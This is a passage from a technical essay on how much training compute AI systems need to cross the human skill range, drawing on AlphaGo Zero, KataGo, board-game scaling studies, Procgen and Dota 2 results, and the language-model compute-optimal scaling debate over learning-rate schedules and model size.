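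Search probably also makes the learning curve steeper, because it adds little strength at the start of training and a great deal by the end. Tian and colleagues note that a search guided by an untrained network plays randomly except in the last few moves of a game, where it can reach the actual score.

Greenblatt guesses that the rate without search might be closer to 1 SD per OOM, but he is unsure whether that would be the better analogy for other kinds of AI. Testing his guess would require rating the network without search at many checkpoints, and Silver and colleagues give such a rating only for the final network.

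The amount of search also affects where the human marks fall. Tian and colleagues found that doubling the number of simulations added about 200 Elo to their finished program. The learning curves used 0.4 seconds per move and the tournament used 5 seconds, which is 3.6 doublings. At that rate, the longer time would add roughly 700 points, enough to move both human marks to much earlier checkpoints. The estimate is rough because the gain from doubling depended on which colour the program played, and games between two versions of one program may exaggerate the gain.

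### Data that improve with the player

At hour 3 of the shorter run, the program's games were mostly greedy attempts to capture stones, much like a human beginner's. By hour 19 they showed the basics of influence, territory and keeping groups of stones alive, and by hour 70 they involved several battles at once. An hour of self-play late in the run uses the same amount of compute as an hour at the start, but it produces much better examples to learn from.

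Some evidence suggests that training on better games speeds up learning. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) notes that Leela Zero, a public project to reproduce AlphaGo Zero, sometimes trained on games by stronger ELF OpenGo networks, which probably made it learn faster. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on a fixed set of human games. That network was stronger at first, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours. The two networks learned from different kinds of target, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality, but it is consistent with the idea that a learning curve keeps rising when the data keep improving.

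This is why the loss formula for language models doesn't apply directly to self-play. In that formula, a token has the same value whenever the model sees it in training, apart from diminishing returns. For self-play, the data term would have to account for the number and quality of games, and the limiting ratio of about one half may not hold.

Self-play also needs compute to get started. The shorter run produced about 68,000 games an hour, so the latest 500,000 games, which the program trained on, covered a little over seven hours. By hour 15 it had stopped training on games from its first seven hours, but the compute for those games still counts towards both human marks.

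A smaller network could have played the early games with much less compute. Wu's program KataGo did this, starting with 6 blocks of 96 channels and growing in three steps to 20 blocks of 256. He approximates the compute for one evaluation as proportional to the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels, so the first network needs about 1/24 as much as the last. Each larger network trained on the same games as the smaller one and replaced it once its loss had caught up.

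Suppose AlphaGo Zero had used a network that needed 1/24 of the compute for its first eight hours and had learned just as much from the games. Those eight hours would have used as much compute as 20 minutes of the actual run. The lower mark would then have come at the equivalent of hour 7.3 and the upper at hour 32.3, for a width of 0.64 OOMs and a rate of 3.0 SDs per OOM. It is a guess that weak early games from a small network would be just as useful, but the example shows how much a compute-heavy start could narrow the width measured from a single run.

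### Elo among programs and among people

Greenblatt's estimate also depends on whether ratings of 2,400 and 4,000 on the program's curve represent the same skill as they would for people. Tian and colleagues give two reasons why self-play ratings tend to be too high. A checkpoint's rating rises whenever it beats the previous checkpoint, even if it plays worse against older opponents. Comparing checkpoints at shorter intervals also raises the final rating, because of how the formula converts win rates into points. In their own run, comparing checkpoints every 25,000 steps gave higher ratings than comparing them every 50,000 steps. Comparing all the checkpoints with each other showed a loss of skill between 300,000 and 400,000 steps that the self-play ratings did not show.

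DeepMind's ratings are less vulnerable to this problem because Silver and colleagues also played the checkpoints against other programs with established ratings. The evidence connecting these ratings to human players is still weak. At 95% confidence, AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol is consistent with it being anywhere from about 160 points weaker than him to about 900 points stronger.

If the program's points are inflated, the true width is greater. Suppose each point it gains above 2,400 is worth only 0.8 of a human point. To match Ke Jie's 3,700, it would then need about 4,025 on its own scale, which it reached at roughly hour 40 by Greenblatt's reading. In that case, his upper mark of 4,000 would be about right.

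A single rating also hides differences in what people and programs find hard. Ladders, long forced capturing sequences, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. ELF OpenGo never fully mastered them, although an early version won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. A checkpoint in the middle of the human range might therefore lose to people it should beat, given its rating.

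### Comparing the two runs

By Wu's formula, the 40-block network takes twice as much compute per evaluation as the 20-block one, since both have 256 channels. The 40-block run played 5.9 times as many games, so it used about 12 times as much compute. It also lasted about 13 times as long, which suggests that both runs did roughly the same amount of arithmetic per hour.

From the end of the shorter run to the end of the longer one, the rating rose by at most about 840 points over 1.07 OOMs, or fewer than 800 points per OOM. Within the shorter run, the rate was nearly 3,800 points per OOM, going by Greenblatt's marks. Part of this difference may come from comparing finished runs instead of checkpoints. But the finished programs are far above the human range, where progress may be slower however it is measured, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

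Within the human range, the only basis for comparing the two runs at equal Elo is Greenblatt's impression that the longer run used more compute to reach both marks. He gives no times for that run. If he is right, the shorter run, which trained the 20-block network, reached both marks with less compute, so including the larger network leaves the estimated width of the range at 0.43 OOMs.

Measuring the width across a family of separately trained models requires networks smaller than 20 blocks, because they might reach 2,400 Elo with less compute. Later research on scaling in board games suggests that AlphaGo Zero's network was small for the run's total compute, but it could still have been too large for the compute used by hour 15. The two runs also differed in their search, as well as in network size and length. For the longer run, DeepMind retuned the search settings using the network from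 the shorter run, and added a table that lets the search reuse positions it reaches by different move orders.

Runs from other laboratories cannot fill the gap either. ELF OpenGo's main run used the same size of network as AlphaGo Zero's shorter run and the same number of simulations per move. It generated about 20 million games in 16 days and reached superhuman strength after nine days, or about 11 million games at an even pace. AlphaGo Zero had played only about 2.5 million when it passed AlphaGo Lee. The two marks are not exactly the same level of play, but the difference of 0.66 OOMs in games is larger than the entire width Greenblatt measured. Taking the lower mark from one program and the upper mark from the other would therefore mostly measure differences between the two implementations.

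## Frontiers drawn through the checkpoints of many runs

Two runs are too few to settle whether AlphaGo Zero's network size distorted its single-run width. Settling this requires many networks of different sizes trained by the same method. Training that many is feasible for small board games and some video games, and three groups of researchers have drawn compute frontiers through the checkpoints of such runs.

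### Hex

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The checkpoints played about 700 million matches against each other, and he calculated Elo ratings from the results. He set perfect play at 0 Elo by having the best checkpoints play MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Anything weaker than perfect play has a negative rating.

Every run roughly follows an S-shaped curve. It starts at random play, improves steadily for a while and then levels off. The frontier, which takes the best checkpoint from any run at each amount of compute, has the same shape. Jones fitted its rising part with a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

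Elo = 510 · log10(C) − 430 · s − 4,400

where C is training compute in FLOP and s is the number of cells along one side of the board. The line begins at the rating of random play, which is 570 − 270 · s, and ends at 0. In between, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 500 Elo.

On the 9×9 board random play is at −1,860 Elo, so the width from random to perfect play is 1,860/510, or 3.6 OOMs. It runs from about 4 × 10^12 FLOP to 1.6 × 10^16. The same constants give the widths for the smaller boards:

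| Board | Elo from random to perfect play | Width in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 240 | 0.5 |
| 5×5 | 780 | 1.5 |
| 7×7 | 1,320 | 2.6 |
| 9×9 | 1,860 | 3.6 |

The paper is inconsistent about how much the gap between random and perfect play grows with each step in board size. The text says 500 Elo, but the fitted constant is 270. The smaller number is almost certainly right, because Jones elsewhere puts the gap on the 9×9 board at about 2,000 Elo, and steps of 500 would make it more than 3,000.

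The width is less sensitive to the rating method than the slope. To check whether intransitive results had distorted the ratings, Jones also rated every checkpoint only by its games against one top-rated opponent. The slope rose to 600 Elo per OOM and the gap on the 9×9 board to 2,150, which again gives 3.6 OOMs. Stretching the Elo scale multiplies the slope and the gap by the same factor, so the width stays the same.

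Jones placed no human players on the curve, so none of these widths is a human range. Two human levels 500 Elo apart on the rising part of the line would have a family width of about one OOM between them, but the study doesn't show where those levels would fall. Jones also plots the individual runs without tabulating their slopes, so the paper gives no single-run width to compare with the frontier. Someone could calculate one from the public models and data.

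The study does help with a problem from AlphaGo Zero, where the amount of search during play affected where the human marks fell. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute cut the search needed for the same Elo by a factor of about 15. If that exchange rate holds at both ends of a range, giving every checkpoint more search divides the training compute for both marks by the same factor, so the family width does not change.

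### Connect Four and Pentago

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) ran a similar experiment on two other games. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into an upright grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five, and they end each turn by rotating one quarter of the board. Neumann and Gros used plain fully connected networks with layers of 4 to 256 neurons. They trained each configuration six times with different random seeds, and the ratings cover 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago.

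They express strength as 10^(Elo/400), so that ten times the strength means 400 more Elo points. A straight line in Elo then becomes a power law in strength, and they fitted two of them:

- For networks trained until they stop improving, strength grows as N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago, where N is the number of parameters.
- Along the compute frontier, strength grows as C^0.55 in both games.

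If strength grows both as N^0.88 and as C^0.55 along the frontier, the best network size N has to grow with compute C as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. The sizes of the agents on the measured frontier follow this prediction closely.

The table also includes their results for Oware, a mancala game in which players capture seeds. The last two rows are calculated from the exponents. If strength follows the same kind of formula as language-model loss, the limiting ratio for a network that is far too large is 1 minus the optimal-size exponent.

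| | Connect Four | Pentago | Oware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for network size | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Exponent for compute | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Exponent for optimal size | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Elo per OOM along the frontier | 220 | 220 | 150 |
| Limiting ratio | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

A tenfold increase in compute raised Elo less than half as much in Connect Four as in Hex. Neumann and Gros do not know why. They suggest the cause may be a difference between the games or Jones's choice to make his networks deeper as well as wider. So a frontier slope measured in one game does not reliably predict the slope in another.

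Inflated self-play ratings probably don't explain the trends. Neumann and Gros built Connect Four opponents of graded strength from a program that solves the game, and used them to rate their AlphaZero agents without playing the agents against each other. The exponent for network size was almost the same.

The individual runs behave as the loss formula for language models would suggest. An agent reaches the frontier, then leaves it and keeps improving for a long time at a worse return on compute. The best use of a fixed compute budget is therefore to stop training well before the network stops improving.

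### Was AlphaGo Zero's network too small?

Neumann and Gros extended their optimal-size trend to the compute that DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero. Both networks are far smaller than the trend predicts. If the trend holds for Go, networks up to 100 times larger would have played better with the same training compute. Neumann and Gros see a possible sign of this in DeepMind's learning curves, which hardly improve over a long final stretch of training.

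If a network is too small, its curve touches the frontier early and then flattens, which makes its single-run width larger than the family width. This would be the opposite of the usual suspicion that progress within one run looks too fast. If it applied to AlphaGo Zero, the family width in Go would be less than the 0.43 OOMs read from its curve.

But a network can be too small for a whole run and still be too large for the part of the run that crosses the human range. If optimal size grows as C^0.62, a network that is k times too small at the end of a run was the right size when the run had used 1/k^1.6 of its compute. AlphaGo Zero's shorter run lasted 72 hours and crossed the upper part of the human range between about hours 15 and 40. That gives the following cases:

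- If the network was 100 times too small at hour 72, it was the right size about three minutes into the run. The whole crossing lies on the flattened part of the curve.
- If it was 10 times too small, it was the right size before hour 2, with the same consequence.
- If it was 2.7 times too small, it was the right size at about hour 15, just as the crossing began.
- If it was less than 1.4 times too small, it was still too large at hour 40, and the usual suspicion is correct.

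So the claim does not need the full factor of 100. A factor of three would be enough to widen the single-run reading.

The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiment, so small errors in the exponent matter. Going by the layer sizes, the largest Connect Four networks have roughly 230,000 parameters. A network like AlphaGo Zero's 20-block one has about 20 million, and one 100 times larger would have 2 billion. That is nearly four orders of magnitude more than the largest network in the experiment, which at this exponent corresponds to more than six orders of magnitude of compute. Using Oware's exponent of 0.49 instead of 0.62 would lower the predicted size about sixfold. Neumann and Gros report that AlphaGo Zero's network is still too small under the Oware trend, though by much less. They also point out that Go is a far larger game than any they studied and that DeepMind used a different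 kind of network.

The trend can also fail within a game. The largest Oware networks played worse than medium-sized ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found the same in Checkers and traced it to the structure of the two games. Players remove pieces until few are left, so different games end in the same small set of positions, and those endings are very common in the training data. The largest Oware networks became better at judging the endings and worse at judging openings, where good judgement matters more. Go and chess do not converge on a few endings, so this failure may not occur there. The Oware result still shows that a trend fitted to smaller networks can fail at larger sizes.

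Go itself also provides some evidence. If the 20-block network had been much too small for the human range, the 40-block network in DeepMind's longer run should have reached the top of the range with less compute, but Greenblatt's impression was that it needed more. This comparison is rough, but it deserves more weight than an extrapolation from Connect Four because it is in the right game and at the right level of play. AlphaGo Zero's network was probably not too small while it crossed the human range, though it may well have been small for its full runs.

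### Intrinsic performance

Elo makes it easy to look for a frontier in a board game. Most tasks have no such scale, and their scores can rise unevenly with skill. In the video game StarPilot, for example, an agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Hilton and colleagues observe that an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but only a little more skill to average 15 or 20.

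Their solution is to measure performance in units of compute. An agent's intrinsic performance is the smallest amount of compute any model in the family needs to reach the same average score. If the minimum for a score is 10^15 FLOP, every agent with that score has an intrinsic performance of 10^15 FLOP, however much compute its own training used.

With this definition, the family width of a range is log10(I2/I1), where I1 and I2 are the intrinsic performances at the bottom and top of the range. A run's excess factor at a checkpoint is the compute it has used so far divided by the checkpoint's intrinsic performance. The score no longer has to rise evenly, as long as it is higher for better agents.

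Hilton and colleagues found that intrinsic performance I approximately follows

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^a + (E_c/E)^b

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are positive constants. This is the formula for reducible loss with I^(−β) on the left and interactions in place of tokens. The exponent β is not free, because intrinsic performance has to equal compute on the frontier. That requires 1/β = 1/a + 1/b.

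They tested the formula on three kinds of task:

- From Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels, they used CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot in easy and hard modes. Network sizes ranged from 1/64 of the standard number of parameters to 8 times that number. Each run lasted 200 million interactions, with three random seeds per size.
- They used a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, with networks from 8 to 4,096 units wide. These runs lasted 14 to 83 billion interactions, with only one seed each.
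- In the third task, an agent had to label handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and got a reward for each correct answer. By changing how far ahead the algorithm looked for the consequences of each action, they could vary the task's horizon from 1 step to 256.

The formula fitted all three well after they excluded the earliest part of training. The next table gives two single-run widths calculated from their fitted constants. One is the limiting ratio for a network that is far too large, and the other is for a network that is exactly the right size at the top of a range whose family width is 1 OOM.

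| Task | Exponent for optimal size | Limiting ratio | Width in OOMs if sized for the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot, easy | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| FruitBot, hard | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| CoinRun, hard | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| CoinRun, easy | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| StarPilot, hard | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| StarPilot, easy | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Dota 2 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Digits, horizon 256 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
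| Digits, horizon 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

Taken at face value, these results imply that an oversized network would cross a range in about a quarter of the family width in Dota 2 and more than half of it in FruitBot. The task matters much less when the network is the right size for the top of the range. The widths for Procgen and Dota 2 are then all between 0.71 and 0.88 OOMs.

Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on the exact exponents, and their reasons apply to the limiting ratios too. Their main reason is that they took checkpoints from single runs instead of training separate models for each budget. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a lower exponent for language models than Kaplan and colleagues did, partly because they used better-fitted schedules, and the Dota 2 exponent of 0.76 might fall in the same way. Hilton and colleagues mention the conjecture that careful measurement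 would give an exponent of about 0.5 in every field, but call their own results inconclusive on it. If the conjecture is right, every limiting ratio in the table should be close to a half.

The exponents also depend on the performance measure. Hilton and colleagues repeated the fit for the same CoinRun training runs using the ratio of failures to successes. The exponent rose from 0.46 to 0.53 in easy mode and from 0.43 to 0.48 in hard mode, which lowers the limiting ratios to 0.47 and 0.52.

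With longer horizons in the digit task, training ended before the largest networks reached the frontier. The fitted curve had to be extrapolated to the point where they would have, and Hilton and colleagues think the exponents for those tasks are probably too low. If so, the limiting ratio of 0.34 at horizon 256 is too high.

The human comparisons in this study are too sparse to give a human range, because each provides only one skill level and a range needs at least two. Hilton and colleagues note that a person playing StarPilot at reduced speed can average around 20 points after a few episodes. For Dota 2, they roughly estimate that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of play to match the performance they extrapolated from the fitted formula for an infinitely wide network after 5 billion interactions.

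### KataGo's growing network

The Go program KataGo is a rough example of a run that stays closer to the frontier because its network grows during training. Wu trained its four network sizes in one 19-day run.

Wu gives the number of training positions, an Elo rating and an approximate human level for the strongest network of each size. The ratings come from games against other programs, on a scale where ELF OpenGo is at about 0. The compute in the table is estimated from the number of positions, the amount of search per position and Wu's formula for compute per evaluation.

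| Network (blocks × channels) | Day it finished | Positions so far | Compute so far (first network = 1) | OOMs after first network | Elo | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 96 | 0.75 | 23 million | 1 | 0 | −1,276 | Strong or top amateur |
| 10 × 128 | 1.75 | 55 million | 5.1 | 0.71 | −850 | Strong professional |
| 15 × 192 | 7.5 | 140 million | 71 | 1.85 | −329 | Superhuman |
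| 20 × 256 | 19 | 241 million | 256 | 2.41 | +76 | Superhuman |

For each recorded position, KataGo searched one move fully and about three others quickly. The number of evaluations per recorded position was about 900 during the first two days and rose to 1,600 afterwards. The estimate for the second network is about 4.5 billion evaluations at the largest network's size, while Wu counts about 2.5 billion at two days. The absolute figures are therefore too high, but the widths are unaffected if all the figures are off by a similar factor. Using the number of games instead of positions changes the first gap only from 0.71 to 0.74 OOMs.

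KataGo passed the best humans between the end of the second network and the end of the third. The width from strong or top amateur to the best human is therefore between 0.71 and 1.85 OOMs. Even the lower bound is well above the 0.43 OOMs for AlphaGo Zero, which used its 20-block network from the first game.

KataGo's wider range is what one would expect if AlphaGo Zero's fixed network was too large for its early training. KataGo's small first network reached the lower mark with little compute, so the ratio of compute between the two marks is large. Other differences between the programs could have contributed. Wu made several improvements to the training method, but three of those he tested separately had little effect early in training and more later. Improvements of that kind would narrow KataGo's range, so they can't explain why it is wider.

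The human levels are a weaker point because they are labels for broad bands. "Strong or top amateur" may be below the 1,000th-best player in the world, Greenblatt's lower mark, and a lower starting point would widen the range even if network size had no effect. Matching Elo ratings can't correct for this, because Wu's scale comes from games among a different set of programs.

KataGo also shows why compute should be measured in arithmetic rather than machine time. The second network needed three times as much arithmetic per evaluation as the first, yet the run produced positions at nearly the same rate with both, about 31 and 32 million a day. The smallest network evidently left the chips underused. Measured in days on the same chips, the gap between the first two networks is log10(1.75/0.75), or 0.37 OOMs, about half the gap in arithmetic.

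A run whose network grows during training follows the frontier only approximately. Wu switched to a larger network when its loss matched the smaller one's, which may not be the point that saves the most compute. He also used only four sizes, with large steps between them. In one of his shorter test runs, which used a fixed and fairly large amount of search for every move, strength jumped when the network grew. If a human level falls inside such a jump, the compute needed to reach it depends on when the developer switched.

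### What an envelope corrects

A checkpoint envelope accounts for model size more directly, because it compares different sizes at every amount of compute. The lower mark can come from a small network and the upper mark from a large one, so neither includes much of the wasted compute that makes the width measured from a single run too small or too large.

The sizes do not have to be very close together. Jones doubled the width of his layers from one network to the next, which roughly quadruples the number of parameters, so some network is always within about a factor of two of the best size. By Kaplan and colleagues' estimate for language models, being off by that much raises the compute needed by only about 0.08 OOMs, and part of this error cancels if it occurs at both ends of the range. It matters more that the sizes extend far enough in both directions and that the runs are long enough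 to reach the frontier. The runs of the largest networks in the digit task were too short to reach it.

Choosing the best of many checkpoints also favours lucky ones. Neumann and Gros tested for this by averaging the six runs of each configuration before drawing the frontier, and the exponents hardly changed. Hilton and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting a smooth formula to all the learning curves at once instead of taking the maximum at each budget.

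An envelope does not correct for unfinished learning-rate schedules. A separate run planned to end where a mid-run checkpoint was saved might have reached the same level with less compute, so an envelope made entirely of such checkpoints will overestimate the compute needed to reach every level.

Whether this changes the width depends on how the saving differs between the two ends:

width with finished runs = envelope width + log10(saving at the bottom) − log10(saving at the top)

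where the saving is the compute at which the envelope reaches a level, divided by the compute that a finished run would need. Suppose the checkpoints at the top come from the ends of runs and have had their full schedule, while those at the bottom come from the middle of runs and a finished run would need 30% less compute. The saving is then 1 at the top and 1/0.7, or 1.43, at the bottom, and the envelope makes the range 0.15 OOMs too narrow. If no checkpoint has had a final reduction and the saving is the same everywhere, the width is correct even though both marks are too high.

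Neumann and Gros list a single learning rate for all their runs, so their frontier is closer to the second case. Hilton and colleagues found that wider networks need lower learning rates, and they adjusted the rate for each size. Neumann and Gros's single rate may therefore have worsened the performance of the largest or smallest networks and shifted the optimal-size trend. For Procgen and the digit task, Hilton and colleagues also used a schedule that depends on how many interactions the agent has had, not on when the run will end, so that checkpoints from any point in a run would be reasonably comparable. They doubted that this was enough, but training separate models for every budget would have multiplied the number of runs.

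## Separate training runs at each compute budget

A checkpoint envelope corrects for model size but not for unfinished learning-rate schedules. Training separate models for each compute budget corrects for both, but the extra compute is worthwhile only if checkpoints from unfinished schedules would give a different width for the human skill range.

### Why an unfinished checkpoint is worse

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. A high rate speeds up early progress. But each step uses only a small random sample of the data, so at a high rate the parameters keep jumping around near a good solution, and lowering the rate lets them settle into it. Language models have mostly used a cosine schedule, in which the rate rises during a short warmup and then falls along half a cosine wave, typically to 10% of its peak at the last planned step.

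In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) measured the loss at points on the straight line between a model's parameters before and after its learning rate fell. The loss fell smoothly along the line, which suggests that the earlier checkpoint was already next to a better solution and only had to descend to it. Averaging the parameters over a stretch of training, which cancels some of their fluctuation without any extra training, also lowered the loss considerably, though not as far as reducing the learning rate did.

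Optimisation theory gives a similar result. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) derives an upper bound on the loss for a simplified class of problems. One part of the bound shrinks as the learning rate rises, and the other grows. When the rate falls at the end of training, the second part drops suddenly, much as the measured loss does in language models.

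Hoffmann and colleagues tested the penalty by planning cosine schedules 1 to 5 times as long as the actual run. Performance was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% too long. They found further evidence of it when they trained each model size with four schedule lengths and picked the best checkpoint from any run at 1,500 different amounts of compute. Every checkpoint they picked came from the last 15% of its run.

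### How the schedule changes the width

As with a checkpoint envelope, the width stays the same if the missing decay multiplies the compute needed to reach both human levels by the same factor. If the schedule ends at the top of the range, the run reaches only the lower level too late, so it looks steeper than it should.

The earlier example had a model sized for the top of the range, both exponents at 1/3, and reducible loss falling from 1.5 to 1. Suppose that in this example a checkpoint at the full learning rate has a loss 0.05 or 0.10 higher than a finished model of the same size trained on the same amount of data. Both penalties are made up for illustration.

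| Points used for the two marks | Width in OOMs, penalty 0.05 | Width in OOMs, penalty 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| A finished run at each mark | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Checkpoints at the full rate at both marks | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| Full rate at the bottom, schedule finished at the top | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The second row is a little too wide because the learning curve is flatter at the top, so making up the same loss there takes a larger multiple of compute.

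A cosine schedule that ends shortly after the top of the range has nearly the same effect as one that ends at the top, because the learning rate is already low by then. Schedules that cut the rate in abrupt steps, like AlphaGo Zero's, don't give this benefit until the first cut. A schedule that ends inside the range, well before the top, can make the range look too wide because, as Hägele and colleagues point out, the final learning rate is generally too low for the model to keep making large progress.

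In this example, the schedule matters less than model size, which varied the width from 0.53 to 1.43 OOMs. The schedule matters more when the range is narrow, because a penalty of 0.05 moves the lower mark by 0.07 OOMs whatever the width. That would be about a sixth of the 0.43 OOMs measured for AlphaGo Zero.

### Two answers on model size

Schedules became a major topic in language modelling because researchers disagreed about how large models should be. Kaplan and colleagues found that optimal model size grows with compute to the power of 0.73, which implies that a developer with ten times as much compute should use about 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.50, which implies that both should grow about 3.2 times. The same exponent sets the limiting ratio for an oversized model.

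Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for nearly all their runs, with a 3,000-step warmup and a cosine decay to zero over 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens. They had tried other schedules and found that the choice made little difference to results at convergence. But compute-optimal training stops long before convergence, so to find the best model for a small budget, they had to read the loss from an early point on a very long schedule.

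Hoffmann and colleagues objected that these early losses are higher than those a run would reach with a schedule of the right length, which makes training on less data look less effective than it is. They argued that this contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of data.

The cleanest measurement in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used separate runs. The experiment covered nine budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, with models of many sizes at each. Every model trained on just enough tokens to use up the budget, with a cosine learning-rate schedule matched to that number of tokens. Models that were too small or too large had a higher final loss, so plotting loss against size gave a U-shaped curve. The lowest point of a parabola fitted to each curve gave the best size for that budget. Across the nine budgets, the best size grew as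 compute to the power 0.49. Repeating the experiment on two other datasets gave exponents of 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for code.

They also compared the two recommendations directly at 10^21 FLOP. A model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to their recommended size, beat one with 4.74 billion, close to the size Kaplan and colleagues would recommend.

This result favours the smaller model, but it doesn't show that schedules caused the disagreement. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that a mismatched schedule makes the loss worse, but not that it changes the best model size. If unfinished schedules raised the loss by the same amount at every model size, the best size would stay the same. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*.

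### What caused the disagreement

Porian and colleagues analysed more than 900 training runs, with models from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first imitated Kaplan and colleagues' setup, then corrected it step by step. The exponents below are for RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. The limiting ratios are calculated from these exponents.

| Setup | Exponent for optimal size | Limiting ratio |
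|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.17 |
| Count the compute of the output layer | 0.706 | 0.29 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.40 |
| Also match the cosine decay to each budget | 0.571 | 0.43 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size instead, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.50 |

The starting exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then got 0.73 after adjusting for the number of tokens processed in each step. Porian and colleagues reproduced the adjusted result and got 0.717. On a second dataset, the same corrections lowered the exponent from 0.864 to 0.518.

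The first correction is to count the compute used by the layer that turns the model's internal state into predictions, which Kaplan and colleagues left out. This layer has over 90% of the parameters that matter for compute in the smallest model tested and 8% in the largest. Leaving it out makes small models seem to need much less compute than they do, so the best model size seems to start out smaller and grow faster as the compute budget increases.

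Warmup had a similar effect. The 3,000 warmup steps took 1.57 billion tokens regardless of model size, more than some of the small models should have trained on in total. These models had to keep training to finish the warmup, so small budgets appeared to favour very small models trained on a lot of data.

Small models also took too few steps. At about half a million tokens per step, a compute-optimal small model trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting for each model size, which brought the exponent to 0.497.

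Matching the learning-rate decay to the budget only moved the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57. On the long schedule, the optimal training length was at most 10 billion tokens for every budget tested, and by that point the cosine schedule had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. The compute-optimal checkpoints had therefore all trained at a nearly constant rate. The last setup also has a constant rate and still gives an exponent of almost exactly 0.5, so Hoffmann and colleagues seem to have had the right exponent but mostly the wrong explanation for the disagreement.

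The experiments of Porian and colleagues are much smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues, so they can't rule out a larger effect of decay at greater scale. They do cover about the same range of compute as the study they were designed to explain. Pearce and Song, working independently with even smaller models, also found that a constant learning rate was enough to reproduce the exponent.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the older explanation, attributing the higher exponent to Kaplan and colleagues' use of early training dynamics instead of runs trained to convergence. But Hoffmann and colleagues did not train to convergence either. Their learning-rate schedules ended when their runs did, while the models could still have improved with more data.

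More recent work on parameter counts fits better with the findings of Porian and colleagues. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* deliberately altered the original models' parameter counts in four ways. The main results held despite large changes, and additive or systematic errors affected them most. Omitting the output layer is a systematic error, since the missing share grows steadily as models get smaller. Nobody outside the original project can check this on the original runs because the raw data are not public, so *Practical Scaling Laws* uses 238 measurements from Porian and colleagues instead.

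### What these errors do to the family width

The same experiments show that a family of separately trained models can also give the wrong width if the smaller models were trained with worse settings than the larger ones. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest budgets but made little difference at the largest. Without these corrections, the family uses too much compute to reach the bottom of the range and about the right amount to reach the top, so the measured width is too narrow.

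Training without learning rate decay has the opposite effect. Porian and colleagues found that cosine decay lowered the loss by more at larger compute budgets. Without it, the loss frontier falls too slowly as compute grows, and the range looks too wide. So a constant learning rate can give the right model size at each budget but the wrong width for the range.

Leaving out the output layer when counting compute also makes the range look wider. In the model family that Porian and colleagues used, it understates compute by a factor of 16 for the smallest model and 1.09 for the largest. If the smallest model set the lower mark and the largest the upper one, the omission alone would add almost 1.2 orders of magnitude to the width. The effect would be negligible for models with many billions of parameters.

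Some of these errors can cancel. Porian and colleagues plotted the lowest loss at each budget for every setup, and the curve for their uncorrected imitation of the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues nearly matched the curve for the fully tuned models. They think this may be a coincidence. Still, an experiment like that one could give roughly the right family width between two losses while being badly wrong about the best model size, and therefore about how quickly an oversized model crosses the range.

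### Branching short decays off one run

Training a new model for each schedule length is expensive. For Porian and colleagues it roughly doubled the compute of an experiment, from 1.54 × 10^20 to 2.99 × 10^20 FLOP. Hägele and colleagues tested a design that reuses most of the training:

1. Train a model at a constant learning rate after the warmup, saving checkpoints along the way.
2. For a given budget, go back to the checkpoint at about 80% of it.
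3. Train a copy on the remaining 20% while lowering the learning rate to zero. The copy is now a finished model for that budget.
4. Continue the main run from the undecayed checkpoint, and repeat for the next budget.

The short final phase is called a cooldown. In a model with 210 million parameters, the loss after a cooldown almost exactly matched that of the best cosine run of the same length, at several lengths. Hägele and colleagues then trained eight model sizes, from 33 million to 360 million parameters, at three lengths each, and the two methods again gave almost the same losses. In long runs, the cooldown can take up less than 20% of the steps. In one run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown over the last 10,000 was nearly enough to match the cosine schedule.

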